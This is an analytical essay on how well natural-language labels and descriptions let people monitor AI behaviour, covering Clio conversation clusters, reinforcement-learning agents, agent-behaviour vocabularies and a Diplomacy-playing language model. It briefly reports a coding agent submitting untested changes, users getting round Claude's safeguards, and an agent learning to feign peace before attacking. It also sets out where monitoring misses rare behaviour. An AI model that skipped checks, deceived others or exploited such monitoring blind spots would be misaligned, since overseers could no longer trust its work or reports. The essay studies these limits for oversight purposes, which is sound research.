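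The base labels describe each request fairly well. At the top level, the philosophy question and the GPU question share a label that would fit almost anything people ask an AI. The third label gets worse at each higher level. The middle level adds "sports business", and the top level describes creating and analysing media, which the player wasn't doing.

A label's wording doesn't always show its level either. A request for help with a Minecraft mod has the label "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design" at both the base and top levels.

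One likely cause is that Claude renames the higher clusters using only the names of the clusters beneath them. A name that covers a varied list of clusters will tend to be broad, and the published prompt for this step, unlike the prompt for base labels, includes no examples from outside the cluster to show Claude what the name should exclude.

### Recovering known topics

To test Clio against known answers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. The team chose 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment", and Claude divided each into narrower topics to write about. Clio then grouped the conversations into base clusters without access to the categories, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of the 20. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

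This is good evidence that Clio groups similar conversations together, but weak evidence about the wording of its labels, because a label only has to be specific enough for Claude to choose among 20 very different categories. For example, one of the narrower topics was how the S&P 500, a US share index, compares with other indexes. If Clio had labelled a cluster on this topic "Answer questions about money", Claude would still have assigned it to financial planning, and every conversation in it would have counted as correct.

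The synthetic conversations were also easier than real ones, since Claude wrote each around a single topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so any other topics it covers go uncounted.

Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English. Claude answers the question in English whatever the language of the conversation, so these figures mainly measure whether it preserves the topic when translating. They may overstate accuracy on real conversations, which probably contain more slang and mixed language than AI-written ones.

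Accuracy fell to 84% on a second synthetic set, with 19,488 conversations in 18 harmful or unethical categories. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which affected both the test conversations and the clustering. They also attribute it partly to overlap between categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Harmful and unethical topics are the ones a safety team most needs to identify correctly.

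The team also let Claude choose the top-level categories. Most were sensible, but many of the conversations about geopolitics ended up in "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The assignment is technically correct, but someone looking for discussions of geopolitics would be unlikely to open that cluster.

### Manual reviews

Members of the team also checked each step by hand:

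| What they checked | Ordinary conversations | Conversations flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 200 conversations | 93% accurate | 98% accurate |
| Titles of 183 base clusters | 99% accurate | 96% accurate |
| Titles of about 180 higher-level clusters | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |

The summary errors were mostly in long conversations with several topics, where Claude left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The most common fault in the flagged base clusters was a title that described the type of harm too generically. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments to base clusters and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations didn't clearly belong.

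These reviews do test the wording, but they measure only recall, like the common test that uses a neuron's strongest inputs. The reviewers didn't count how many conversations in other clusters also fitted a title, so a title as broad as "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" counts as accurate.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. An analyst who estimates how common the behaviour is from the size of just one of these clusters will get too low a figure.

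### Assigning unseen texts to labels

In a more demanding test, a judge sees the labels of all the clusters and a text that the labeller hasn't seen, and has to decide which cluster the text came from. Suppose one cluster contains requests to fix Python code, another contains requests to fix JavaScript code, and both are labelled "Fix programming errors". A reviewer who checks each label against the members of its cluster will pass both, but a judge who has to choose between the two clusters will be right only half the time. If the labels named the languages, the judge would nearly always be right.

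Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) tested cluster labels in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, while studying which subjects were missing from speech datasets. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 64 clusters of text. For each cluster, it read texts from near the centre and from the nearest neighbouring clusters, then wrote a title, a description, and criteria for what to include and exclude. A judge then assigned held-out texts to the 64 labels and was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

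The labels are informative, since the judge did 35 times better than chance, but someone who used them to sort new texts would put 44% in the wrong cluster. Some of those errors probably come from the clusters, because k-means divides texts even where they vary continuously. Others may come from the judge, or from labels that fit the centre of a cluster better than its edges. A tester could separate these causes by giving the judge a few sample texts from each cluster instead of its label. If accuracy rose sharply, the labels would be leaving out information that the samples contain.

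The 56% isn't comparable with Clio's 94%. Clio's test had fewer categories, which people had chosen to be distinct, and it sorted whole clusters, so a few unusual conversations made little difference. The Clio paper includes no test in which a judge assigns single conversations to base labels. A judge could hardly compare thousands of labels, but a tester could offer the correct label and its nine nearest neighbours. Guessing would then score 10%, and the errors would show which labels readers are likely to confuse.

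### Examples from outside the cluster

A labeller that sees only the members of a cluster can find what they have in common, but not which of those things distinguish the cluster from others. For example, "Help with Python code" fits 50 requests for help with Python programs that collect data from websites, but it also fits 50 requests for help with Python programs that draw charts. A labeller that sees both groups can tell that the label for the first should mention collecting data from websites.

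The outside examples work best when they are close to the cluster, for the same reason that hard negatives are useful in testing feature descriptions. Clio uses the closest outside answers. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra et al., 2025) gives the labeller ten summaries from inside the cluster and ten from outside. It reports that the outside summaries improve the descriptions, but its main results don't include a comparison without them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

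Close examples can also mislead. If k-means has split one topic in two, the answers just outside a cluster are about the same topic as those inside it, and a labeller told to distinguish them may rely on an accidental difference. Soroka's team reduces this risk by starting with too many clusters and asking a model whether each pair of similar clusters should be merged. On most of their datasets, repeated runs then produced nearly the same clusters.

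### Privacy against specificity

In Clio's labelling prompt, Tamkin and colleagues ask Claude for specific names because "specificity is necessary for monitoring", but they also instruct it to leave out anything that could identify a person or a small organisation. In their test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. This fell to about 1.5% after the summary step, and the automated auditor found none in the final cluster labels. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

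Some of the lost detail is useful. In the Roblox example, the summary names the game, Jailbreak, despite the rule against proper nouns, but the base label mentions only "competitive gaming", so someone studying that game would have no way to find the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the privacy measures may also hide clusters about public figures and organisations.

Minimum cluster sizes can hide rare behaviour. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations and drops clusters with fewer than 50. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000 will appear about 25 times, too few for its own cluster even if the algorithm groups every case together. With a minimum of 500, a behaviour would need to occur in at least one conversation out of 500 to get its own cluster. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small, so rare cases may end up in a larger cluster whose label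 doesn't mention them. An analyst who finds no label for a dangerous behaviour therefore can't conclude that it didn't happen.

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, measured this trade-off on 3,000 synthetic conversations, many with planted email addresses and other identifying strings. When the cluster descriptions quoted sample conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. Combining a minimum cluster size of 25 with automatic redaction stopped all the measured leaks but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The remaining clusters held 93% of the planted strings, which suggests that the rule removed many small topics but few conversations. Mehta used a simple pipeline, not Clio. Descriptions made of keywords avoid quoting users.

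For a formal guarantee, the labeller has to work with even less. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible outputs, the system M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, one conversation can raise the probability of any output by only about 10%. To protect privacy, Urania picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. It adds random noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation. If the list contains "programming" but not "web scraping", descriptions can't reliably distinguish web scraping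 from other programming.

Clio offers no such guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of it with synthetic targets. They dispute that Clio's layers of protection are enough, and they don't think Anthropic's later privacy audit settles the matter.

In that audit, a team from Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from published labels and failed. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its label contained distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make labels less likely to repeat distinctive wording. These changes should improve privacy but will probably make the labels less informative about unusual uses.

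### The 2026 pilot

The audit covered data from a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. The groups wrote the questions, Anthropic ran the system, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing the output. The staff altered or removed less than 5% of clusters in each study, mainly where a label described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected its wording had produced misleading labels.

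Anthropic (2026) reports early findings from all three. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford asked what work people bring to Claude and what they keep for themselves. It found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted. Both figures depend on how Claude classified borderline conversations. The researchers couldn't read these to check whether, for example, Claude had counted a casual legal question as consequential.

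The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. But Claude judged both the users' feelings and its own behaviour from the same text. If a warm reply makes Claude more likely to rate the user as happy, warmth and happiness will correlate in the ratings even if the user wasn't happy. People could test for this by rating the users' messages without seeing Claude's replies, but they would need access to the conversations.

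METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It compared the time tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Newer models appeared to save more time. METR also found that the estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This is reassuring, but if every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would be the same and every speed-up would look twice as large.

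All three groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over weeks of repeated runs, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

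Anthropic's guidance for reading the results describes two ways labels exaggerate problems. First, if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one, so when researchers ask what Claude did wrong, it will find a fault even in a good reply. Second, the labelling prompts slightly favour names that describe harm. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster's label can therefore sound more serious than most of the conversations in it.

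The guidance recommends giving Claude an explicit "nothing notable" option and using fixed categories to measure how common something is. Open-ended clusters suit this less well because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The guidance also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. The 2024 paper includes no validation of questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which were Oxford's main subjects.

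Anthropic could check Claude's answers to such questions without showing outsiders any conversations. Its staff read 200 conversations in 2024 to test the summaries. They could do the same for each new question and publish how often they agreed with Claude.

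## Skill clusters in game-playing agents

Clusters can also summarise what an AI agent does. An agent that has learned to play a video game has a policy π, which gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in situation s. The policy is spread over a neural network's weights, so nobody can simply read it, and the agent's score reveals little about it. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained groups of three agents that earned reward by climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar rewards even though two of the three agents behaved differently. An overseer therefore needs a description of the policy itself, from which they can predict what the agent will do in situations nobody has watched.

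### From game frames to eight clusters

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024), Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal looked for such descriptions in Procgen, a collection of simple games that generate new levels automatically. In one of the games, Ninja, the agent jumps from ledge to ledge to reach a mushroom at the end of the level. The NeurIPS conference published a later version as *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2025).

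The agent's network converts each game frame into a long list of activations. An added module reduces this list to two numbers, y, which place the frame on a flat map. The module then compares y with eight learned centres, e₁ to e₈, and assigns the frame to the nearest:

cluster = the k that minimises ‖y − eₖ‖

The network chooses an action using the cluster number and the original activations. The module trains along with the agent, and a control factor limits its influence early in training. Zhang and colleagues report that agents with the module score about as well as those without it.

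Earlier researchers usually used an algorithm called t-SNE to draw such maps after training, but the results changed with the random seed and the number of frames. The new maps were stable, and the same clusters recurred across episodes.

These clusters are part of the agent, unlike Anthropic's conversation clusters, because the cluster number helps determine which action the agent takes. The descriptions, which the researchers wrote by hand, are separate from the agent and cover what it does while a cluster is active. Learning how the cluster number itself affects the agent would require changing the number and observing what happens.

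The number of clusters also affects how easy they are to describe. A cluster may combine several skills if there are too few clusters, or a single skill may be split between clusters if there are too many. Zhang and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 12 clusters. They warn that incomplete or ambiguous descriptions make a policy harder to analyse.

### How much the descriptions predict

Some of the descriptions would help a reader guess the agent's next move much more than others:

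| Description | What a reader can predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Walks on the ledge and prepares to jump to a higher ledge" | A jump upwards, soon | How near the edge the agent jumps |
| "Makes small jumps in the middle of the scene" | More small jumps | Why it jumps, in which direction and when it stops |
| "Learns the skill of movement at the top of the scene" | The agent's rough position | Almost everything it does there |

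The last description is the least informative. "Learns" refers to training, but the reader wants to know what the trained agent does, and "movement" could mean running, jumping or falling.

The description of one Ninja cluster includes two separate meanings. Including both is better than omitting one, but a reader who knows only that the agent is in this cluster must guess which applies. If one meaning covered 80% of the frames, a reader who always guessed it would be wrong one time in five. The description would be more useful if it included each meaning's share of the frames, or the situations that lead to each behaviour.

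A vague description becomes easier to test when it has a condition, an action and an exception. "Makes small jumps in the middle of the scene" might become "When the next ledge is level and close, the agent makes small jumps to the right, unless there is a bomb on the ledge". The details here are invented, and only experiments could establish the real ones, but each part suggests an experiment:

| Part | Wording | Test |
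|---|---|---|
| Condition | The next ledge is level and close | Raise the ledge or move it away, and check whether the small jumps stop |
| Action | Small jumps to the right | Record the height and direction of each jump |
| Exception | There is a bomb on the ledge | Add a bomb to an otherwise identical level |

The original wording would survive all three tests, whatever the results, because it doesn't commit to any of these details.

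### The mushroom and the wall

The description of cluster 7 in Ninja sounds much more precise. According to it, the agent moves towards the right edge of the scene and touches the mushroom. Touching the mushroom is the aim of the game, so an overseer would naturally conclude that the agent recognises its goal and goes to it.

Zhang and colleagues found that the trigger is the wall on the right-hand side, not the mushroom. The two usually appear together at the end of a level, so the description fits what the agent normally does. When the wall is in view without the mushroom, the agent can pace back and forth.

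The two explanations make the same predictions in ordinary play and different ones elsewhere:

| In view | If the mushroom is the trigger | If the wall is the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and mushroom | The agent goes right and touches the mushroom | The same |
| Wall only | Cluster 7 stays off | Cluster 7 is active and the agent may pace back and forth |
| Mushroom only | The agent goes to the mushroom | Cluster 7 may stay off and the agent may ignore the mushroom |
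| Neither | Cluster 7 stays off | The same |

An overseer who relied on the description would make several mistakes. If they measured how often the agent finishes a level by counting entries into cluster 7, they would also count the times it got stuck at a wall. If the agent kept running out of time, they might look for a fault in its jumping and overlook its pacing. They would also expect the agent to follow the mushroom if a designer moved the mushroom to the middle of the level, though the wall explanation gives no reason to think it would.

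Watching more clips is an inefficient way to find the error. If the mushroom is present on 95% of the agent's visits to the wall, someone who watches five random visits has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of never seeing the wall without the mushroom. Editing the levels so that the wall and the mushroom each appear without the other would test the explanations directly.

A better description would be "When there is a wall on the right, the agent moves towards it and touches the mushroom, but it may pace back and forth if there is no mushroom." Shortening a description can easily make it worse. On their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues label the cluster "touching the mushroom", which omits the right edge, even though that was the only hint of the real trigger.

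### Ratings by 15 people

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to rate the clusters in the games Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper on a five-point scale. The raters judged whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, whether the clips matched the description, and whether the skills helped them understand the agent's decisions. The mean ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50.

FruitBot, in which a robot steers through gaps in walls and collects fruit, had lower ratings than the other games. The researchers attribute this to words in its descriptions that require judgement, such as "near" and "left". One rater may think a robot is near a wall when another doesn't. This explanation is plausible, and they could test it by defining "near" as a fixed distance and repeating the ratings.

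The ratings suggest that people can recognise the skills, but the raters saw only descriptions that the researchers considered correct. A rating of 4.3 would be much more convincing if the raters had also scored descriptions from other clusters and given them an average of 1.5, but it would mean little if that average were 3.9.

Even with that control, the ratings wouldn't reveal the problem with cluster 7. A rater who watches the agent run to the right edge and touch a mushroom should agree that the clip matches the description. The ratings measure only recall, as does the common test that uses a neuron's strongest inputs.

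A prediction task would better match what an overseer needs. Participants could see paused games, some from levels with a wall and no mushroom, and predict what the agent will do next. Only one of two groups would have the descriptions. It would also be easy to ask a judge to assign unseen clips to the labels, since there are only eight labels.

### Descriptions in temporal logic

Vague words like "near" can be defined with numbers. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) does this for combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. Two groups of units are in "melee" range if the distance between them is at most 5% of the maximum on the board, "close" if it is at most 10%, and "far" otherwise.

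The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes each from an expert agent with hand-written rules, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that acted at random. They sorted the expert's and the trained agent's episodes into four clusters each. Software then searched for descriptions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of its two templates is

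F(C AND X(G[0,d;r](A)))

F means "at some point", X means "from the next step", and G means "throughout". The formula means that at some point condition C holds, and the agent then performs action A in at least a fraction r of the next d steps. The other template means that the agent performs an action until it reaches a goal. The fraction r makes the rules "soft". Without it, "always attacks" would be false for an agent that attacks 95% of the time.

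To find formulas that are distinctive as well as true, the software computes the KL divergence between the share p of the cluster's episodes that satisfy a formula and the share q of the random agent's episodes that do:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In one cluster, the expert's units came close to the enemy's command centre in every episode. The random agent's units also did this in half of its episodes, so D is only about 0.7 (ln 2). Another formula for the expert is that when it has aircraft, they target the command centre for the next 60 steps. This held in every episode of its cluster and essentially none of the random agent's, so it has the highest possible score, about 23. It is also a good description in ordinary terms because it includes a condition, an action and a duration.

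The expert's rules can be used to check the formulas, and Sequeira and colleagues found that the two matched well. This is better evidence than ratings of plausibility, although the researchers had used those rules to help choose the 51 features available to the formulas. They didn't test whether people could predict the agents' behaviour from the formulas.

A precisely worded description can still name something that only accompanies the real cause of a behavior, as with the mushroom and the wall. In one cluster, the expert often left its ground units idle. The formula "when there is no enemy Starport, the ground units do nothing for 200 steps" scored 1.76, and the same formula with "no defended Starport" scored 1.78. (A Starport is a building that provides aircraft when captured.) The expert's real rule is to do nothing when none of its five rules for attacking applies. Both formulas name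 circumstances that tend to accompany this, and their scores are too close to give much reason to prefer one. In Ninja, "wall on the right" and "mushroom on the right" would probably score almost the same too, and the software could include the wall in a formula only if someone had put it on the list of features.

Readers can also use the numbers to find errors that a plausible interpretation misses. The published results for the trained agent appear to swap two clusters, one with 205 episodes and one with 2. The formulas listed for the larger cluster hold in exactly half or all of its episodes, as expected if it had only two. The formulas listed for the smaller cluster have rates such as 0.96 and 0.85, which are impossible with two episodes. The researchers nevertheless judged the formulas listed for the larger cluster consistent with what they had seen in its replays. Readers would have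 had little chance of noticing the apparent swap if the researchers had published only sentences.

### Written summaries of a whole policy

Most people find formulas hard to read, but a language model can summarise a policy in ordinary prose. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested this approach on seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Software turned each agent's observations and actions over 50 episodes into sentences, which GPT-4 Turbo then summarised.

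The researchers generated ten summaries per agent, converted them into lists of numbers and ranked them by closeness to the average. Summaries near the average were more general and those further away more specific, so the researchers chose the fifth closest as a compromise. The summary for an agent that acted at random correctly described "unstructured behavior", which is encouraging given how readily explainers find patterns in meaningless features.

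Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent they were assigned and wrote their own summaries. Counting partial matches as half, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries covered 81.4% of the students' points on average, and the students agreed with 81.9% of its points. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Agreement is weaker evidence for claims about rare situations, which may not have come up in two minutes of video.

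In a separate study, 192 people compared the written summaries with videos of selected moments from the agents' play. They rated the text higher on every question, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. The participants then received either a written or a video summary and tried to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Neither format was significantly better for any of the three agents tested, and the small differences didn't all favour the same format.

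For an agent that could see only nearby squares, people with the written summary were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about the Ninja raters' view that the skill descriptions helped them understand the agent. People can strongly prefer an explanation that doesn't measurably improve their performance.

Some participants also thought the summaries described more than the agent's behaviour. One believed they had learned about the "code that the agent is using", such as a rule to always turn right at a wall. But the agent's policy is a trained neural network, and GPT-4 Turbo inferred the rule from the agent's observations and actions. The rule may predict the agent's moves well, but the summary can't show that the network follows it, or that the agent would still turn right in an unfamiliar maze.

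### A shared vocabulary for agents

Free text also makes agents hard to compare, since two writers may describe the same behaviour differently, one as "checks its work" and the other as "reflects on the result". In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed vocabulary, Act-ONOMY, for agents based on language models, such as coding agents, which leave a written record of their reasoning and actions. It has 10 actions, such as planning and evaluating, divided into 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories. The researchers developed it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in published papers.

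An AI tool searches an agent's record for passages that indicate a behaviour and labels each passage at all three levels. It keeps the quoted passage next to the label so that an overseer can check the label. An analyst who sees only Anthropic's cluster names can't make that check.

The finer the categories, the less people agree on them. The table gives Cohen's kappa:

| Level | Between people | Between AI models | Between people and AI models |
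|---|---|---|---|
| Action (10) | 0.81 | 0.69–0.85 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Subaction (46) | 0.44 | 0.64–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Leaf (120) | 0.27 | 0.59–0.76 | 0.27–0.33 |

At the leaf level, people chose the same label for only 30% of 90 quotes. AI models agreed with one another far more than with people, so agreement among models is not evidence that a person would read the passage the same way. The comparison is approximate because the columns come from different samples, and the column comparing people with models covers only 36 quotes.

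This limits the most interesting use of the labels. In one record, a coding agent recognised that it should test its changes, noted that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted the changes anyway. An overseer would want to know how often this happens, but finding out depends on leaf labels. Gao and colleagues found the pattern in 4 of 16 failed tasks and 1 of 16 successful ones. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

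The 10 broad actions are more dependable. When the researchers repeatedly drew separate samples of 25 records, samples from the same agent had much more similar mixes of actions than samples from different agents. On software tasks, for example, "executing" made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's. Free-text descriptions can't be compared this way until someone sorts them into common categories.

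But researchers using a fixed vocabulary can count only the distinctions it contains. A label such as "moves to goal" would apply to the Ninja agent whether it responded to the mushroom or the wall, so counting the label more accurately wouldn't reveal the difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a widely used vocabulary can constrain how researchers describe new behaviour. Their tool can propose a new category when none fits, and they publish numbered versions of the vocabulary because counts made with different categories aren't directly comparable. They also advise anyone deciding whether to release an agent to read the original records alongside the labels.

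Most overseers would probably be best served by both broad fixed labels, to count and compare behaviour, and free text, to explain the cases that matter. The text should include the condition and any known exceptions, with numbers where a word like "near" would be ambiguous. An overseer could then use a label to count how often the Ninja agent reaches the right edge, and learn from the text that reaching it doesn't mean the agent has found the mushroom.

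## A Diplomacy training run and two studies of human use

The people who rated the Ninja descriptions said they were helpful, but nobody measured whether the descriptions helped them do a task better. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected both opinions and task results for a language model that learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Experts approved of most of the descriptions, but many descriptions didn't help people with a simple task, and some seem to have misled them.

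### Two training runs and three kinds of description

In Diplomacy, seven players command rival European powers and compete for territories called supply centres. They exchange messages between moves, so they can form and break alliances. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, to play the game. The model received 1 point for each supply centre it gained, minus 1 for each it lost, plus 0.02 for each message it sent during a movement phase.

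The team recorded two training runs, one in which the model improved and one in which it stopped improving. Each had 25 steps of 128 games, for 6,400 games in total. Most of the analysis uses 900 games from the successful run. A transcript is about 50,000 tokens long, so nobody could read even those 900 in full.

One set of descriptions came from AI summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each transcript in about 10,000 tokens, then combined the 36 summaries from each training step into one report, also about 10,000 tokens long. Claude Opus 4.5 read the reports and proposed 14 ways the agent had changed, such as hiding planned attacks behind offers of peace. Each report covers about 1.8 million tokens of play, 180 times its own length, so it can preserve broad strategy but will lose most habits of wording.

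The other two sets came from SAE features, either singly or in groups. The SAE was for Gemma 3 27B, which never played the game. Gemma processed the transcripts, and its features served as tags on the text. If a feature for royal titles fires, Qwen has written something that Gemma represents as a royal title. The tag indicates nothing about Qwen's activations, but the method works even when researchers have no access to the model under study.

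The software kept up to 100 of the strongest features on each token and ignored any text that Qwen hadn't written. For each feature, it reduced a game to one number, such as the feature's total activation, and tested whether that number rose or fell over training. One of its tests was Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of games and d is the difference between a game's rank by training step and its rank by activation. Suppose five games from steps 1 to 5 have totals of 0, 3, 2, 9 and 40. Only the second and third are out of order, each by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A final total of 10 would give the same result.

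Totals also rise if the agent writes more, so longer output may partly explain why about 60% of the features became more active over training.

### Grouping features

An AI explainer described each promising feature from passages on which the feature fired, much as Delphi does. It also rated, from 1 to 5, how coherent the feature was and how much it revealed about the agent's behaviour. The team dropped features that scored below 3 on the second rating. They then used another prompt to have an AI sort the rest into themes, keeping rising and falling features apart, and describe each theme.

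The team's instructions to the grouping model give the example of a feature that fires on "our" and "your". This feature isn't very informative alone, but together with features for phrases like "work together" and "I propose", it supports a description of how the agent talks when it builds alliances.

Four features in another group, including ones for "empire" and "royal titles", became more active over training, and two of them rose sharply at step 13. The agent, which played France, had begun to write like Napoleon. Yan and colleagues confirmed the trend by counting related keywords in its messages.

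A group is active in more places than any one of its features, which makes the behaviour easier to find. But a passage may show only one part of the group's description, and the reader doesn't know which part to expect.

### Three tests of the same descriptions

Yan and colleagues tested the descriptions with experts, AI judges and volunteers:

| Test | AI summaries | Groups of features | Single features |
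|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, rated by three experts | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Descriptions that significantly helped AI judges | 3 of 14 | 26 of 29 | 9 of 20 |
| Descriptions with which people did better than the baseline | 1 of 6 | 7 of 12 | Not tested |

The experts had all helped to build the training environment. They rated 54 descriptions, each with three example passages, without knowing which method had produced them. For helpfulness, they answered yes or no to whether they would want to explore the description further and would be able to. The difference between 0.90 and 0.85 is too small to matter with three raters. Single features were rated lower partly because they were a random sample of the 200 that changed most, whereas the groups had passed the filter for interest.

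Three AI models served as judges. They read two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and had to pick the later one. They answered once without a description and once with it. The team compared the two sets of answers with McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that changed. For example, if 12 answers go from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 0.035. A description passed if accuracy rose and this probability was below 0.05.

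The advantage of groups doesn't seem to come from the filter here. Single features that passed the filter did better than unfiltered ones but still worse than groups, and groups built without the filter did about as well as those built with it.

The judges agreed more when they had a description. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.04 without a description to 0.61 with one. But the test treats the three judges' answers to a pair as independent. Answers that agree this often aren't independent, so the probabilities are probably too low. The passes for single features and summaries are also hard to check, because the February 2026 version of the paper lists only nine of these descriptions with their probabilities, and none is below 0.05.

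### The same task with 32 people

The volunteers did the same task with 18 of the descriptions and gave 277 responses. Each description had five pairs of excerpts. Participants first judged the pairs without help, then saw them again with a description. This comes close to measuring what *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calls the behavioural value of an explanation, which is the causal effect that giving people the explanation has on their decisions.

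Without a description, people were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. With one, accuracy ranged from zero to 100%. The best description, of the agent dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain", raised accuracy by 52 points. The worst group description, about the use of foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, and the worst summary, about the agent having less trouble over time with the tool for submitting orders, lowered it by 48. On average, group descriptions raised accuracy by about 9 points and summaries lowered it by more than 16, so these effects roughly cancel out over all 18 descriptions.

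The AI judges' results were a poor guide to these. The table pairs descriptions that cover the same behaviour in the two tests, though their wording differs:

| Behaviour | Source | Change for AI judges (points) | Change for people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into spheres | Group | +42 | +52 |
| Speaking like an emperor | Group | +47 | +35 |
| Switching to foreign languages | Group | +34 | −28 |
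| Concentrating attacks on Germany | Summary | +20 | +41 |
| Offering peace while planning to attack | Summary | +27 | −23 |

### Why descriptions that experts liked failed

The experts judged whether a change was worth investigating, whereas the volunteers had to recognise it in a short excerpt. A description can pass the first test and fail the second if the excerpt doesn't contain the behaviour. Yan and colleagues report that this happened with foreign languages, where several of the pairs contained no instance of the behaviour. If a behaviour appears in a share q of the pairs, and people recognise it every time and guess on the rest, their accuracy is

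q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

With the behaviour in two pairs out of five, even perfect readers would average only 70%.

The instances are missing even though the team centred these excerpts on passages where the group's features fired strongly, so the features must also fire strongly on passages that don't fit the description. Another group has the same problem. Its description is about offering specific concessions in return for specific commitments, but one of the examples the team later used for it only reaffirms an alliance with Russia and announces plans for an attack. People given this description were right 46% of the time.

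Other cues were present but too subtle for people to notice in a few minutes. Many of the summaries were also hard to use because they describe behaviour that unfolds over a whole game. For example, a reader told that the agent increasingly offers peace just before attacking needs to see both the offer and the attack, because in 250 tokens a false offer looks exactly like a sincere one. Accuracy with this description was 25%.

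None of this explains why people did worse than guessing. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's framework, an ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because they know how reliable it is and can ignore it. People's poor results must therefore come from how they used the descriptions, or from chance.

One likely mistake is misreading the direction of change. Three of the 18 descriptions were of a behaviour that became less common, and accuracy with these was 25%, 20% and 0%, compared with an average of 55% for the other 15. A reader who looks for the excerpt that matches "struggles to submit orders" and picks it as the later one will be wrong whenever the description is right. Yan and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, but it would be easy to test by rewording the descriptions, for example as "submits orders with fewer problems".

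### Few responses and selected excerpts

The results for individual descriptions are very uncertain. Each description had about 15 responses, which seem to include answers people gave before they saw it. That would leave about eight given with the description. The published accuracies fit numbers of this size, since 0.89 is 8 out of 9, 0.71 is 5 out of 7 and 0.46 is 6 out of 13. With eight people who each answered one pair twice, McNemar's test would need at least six changed answers, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05. The paper doesn't report a p-value for any of the 18 descriptions.

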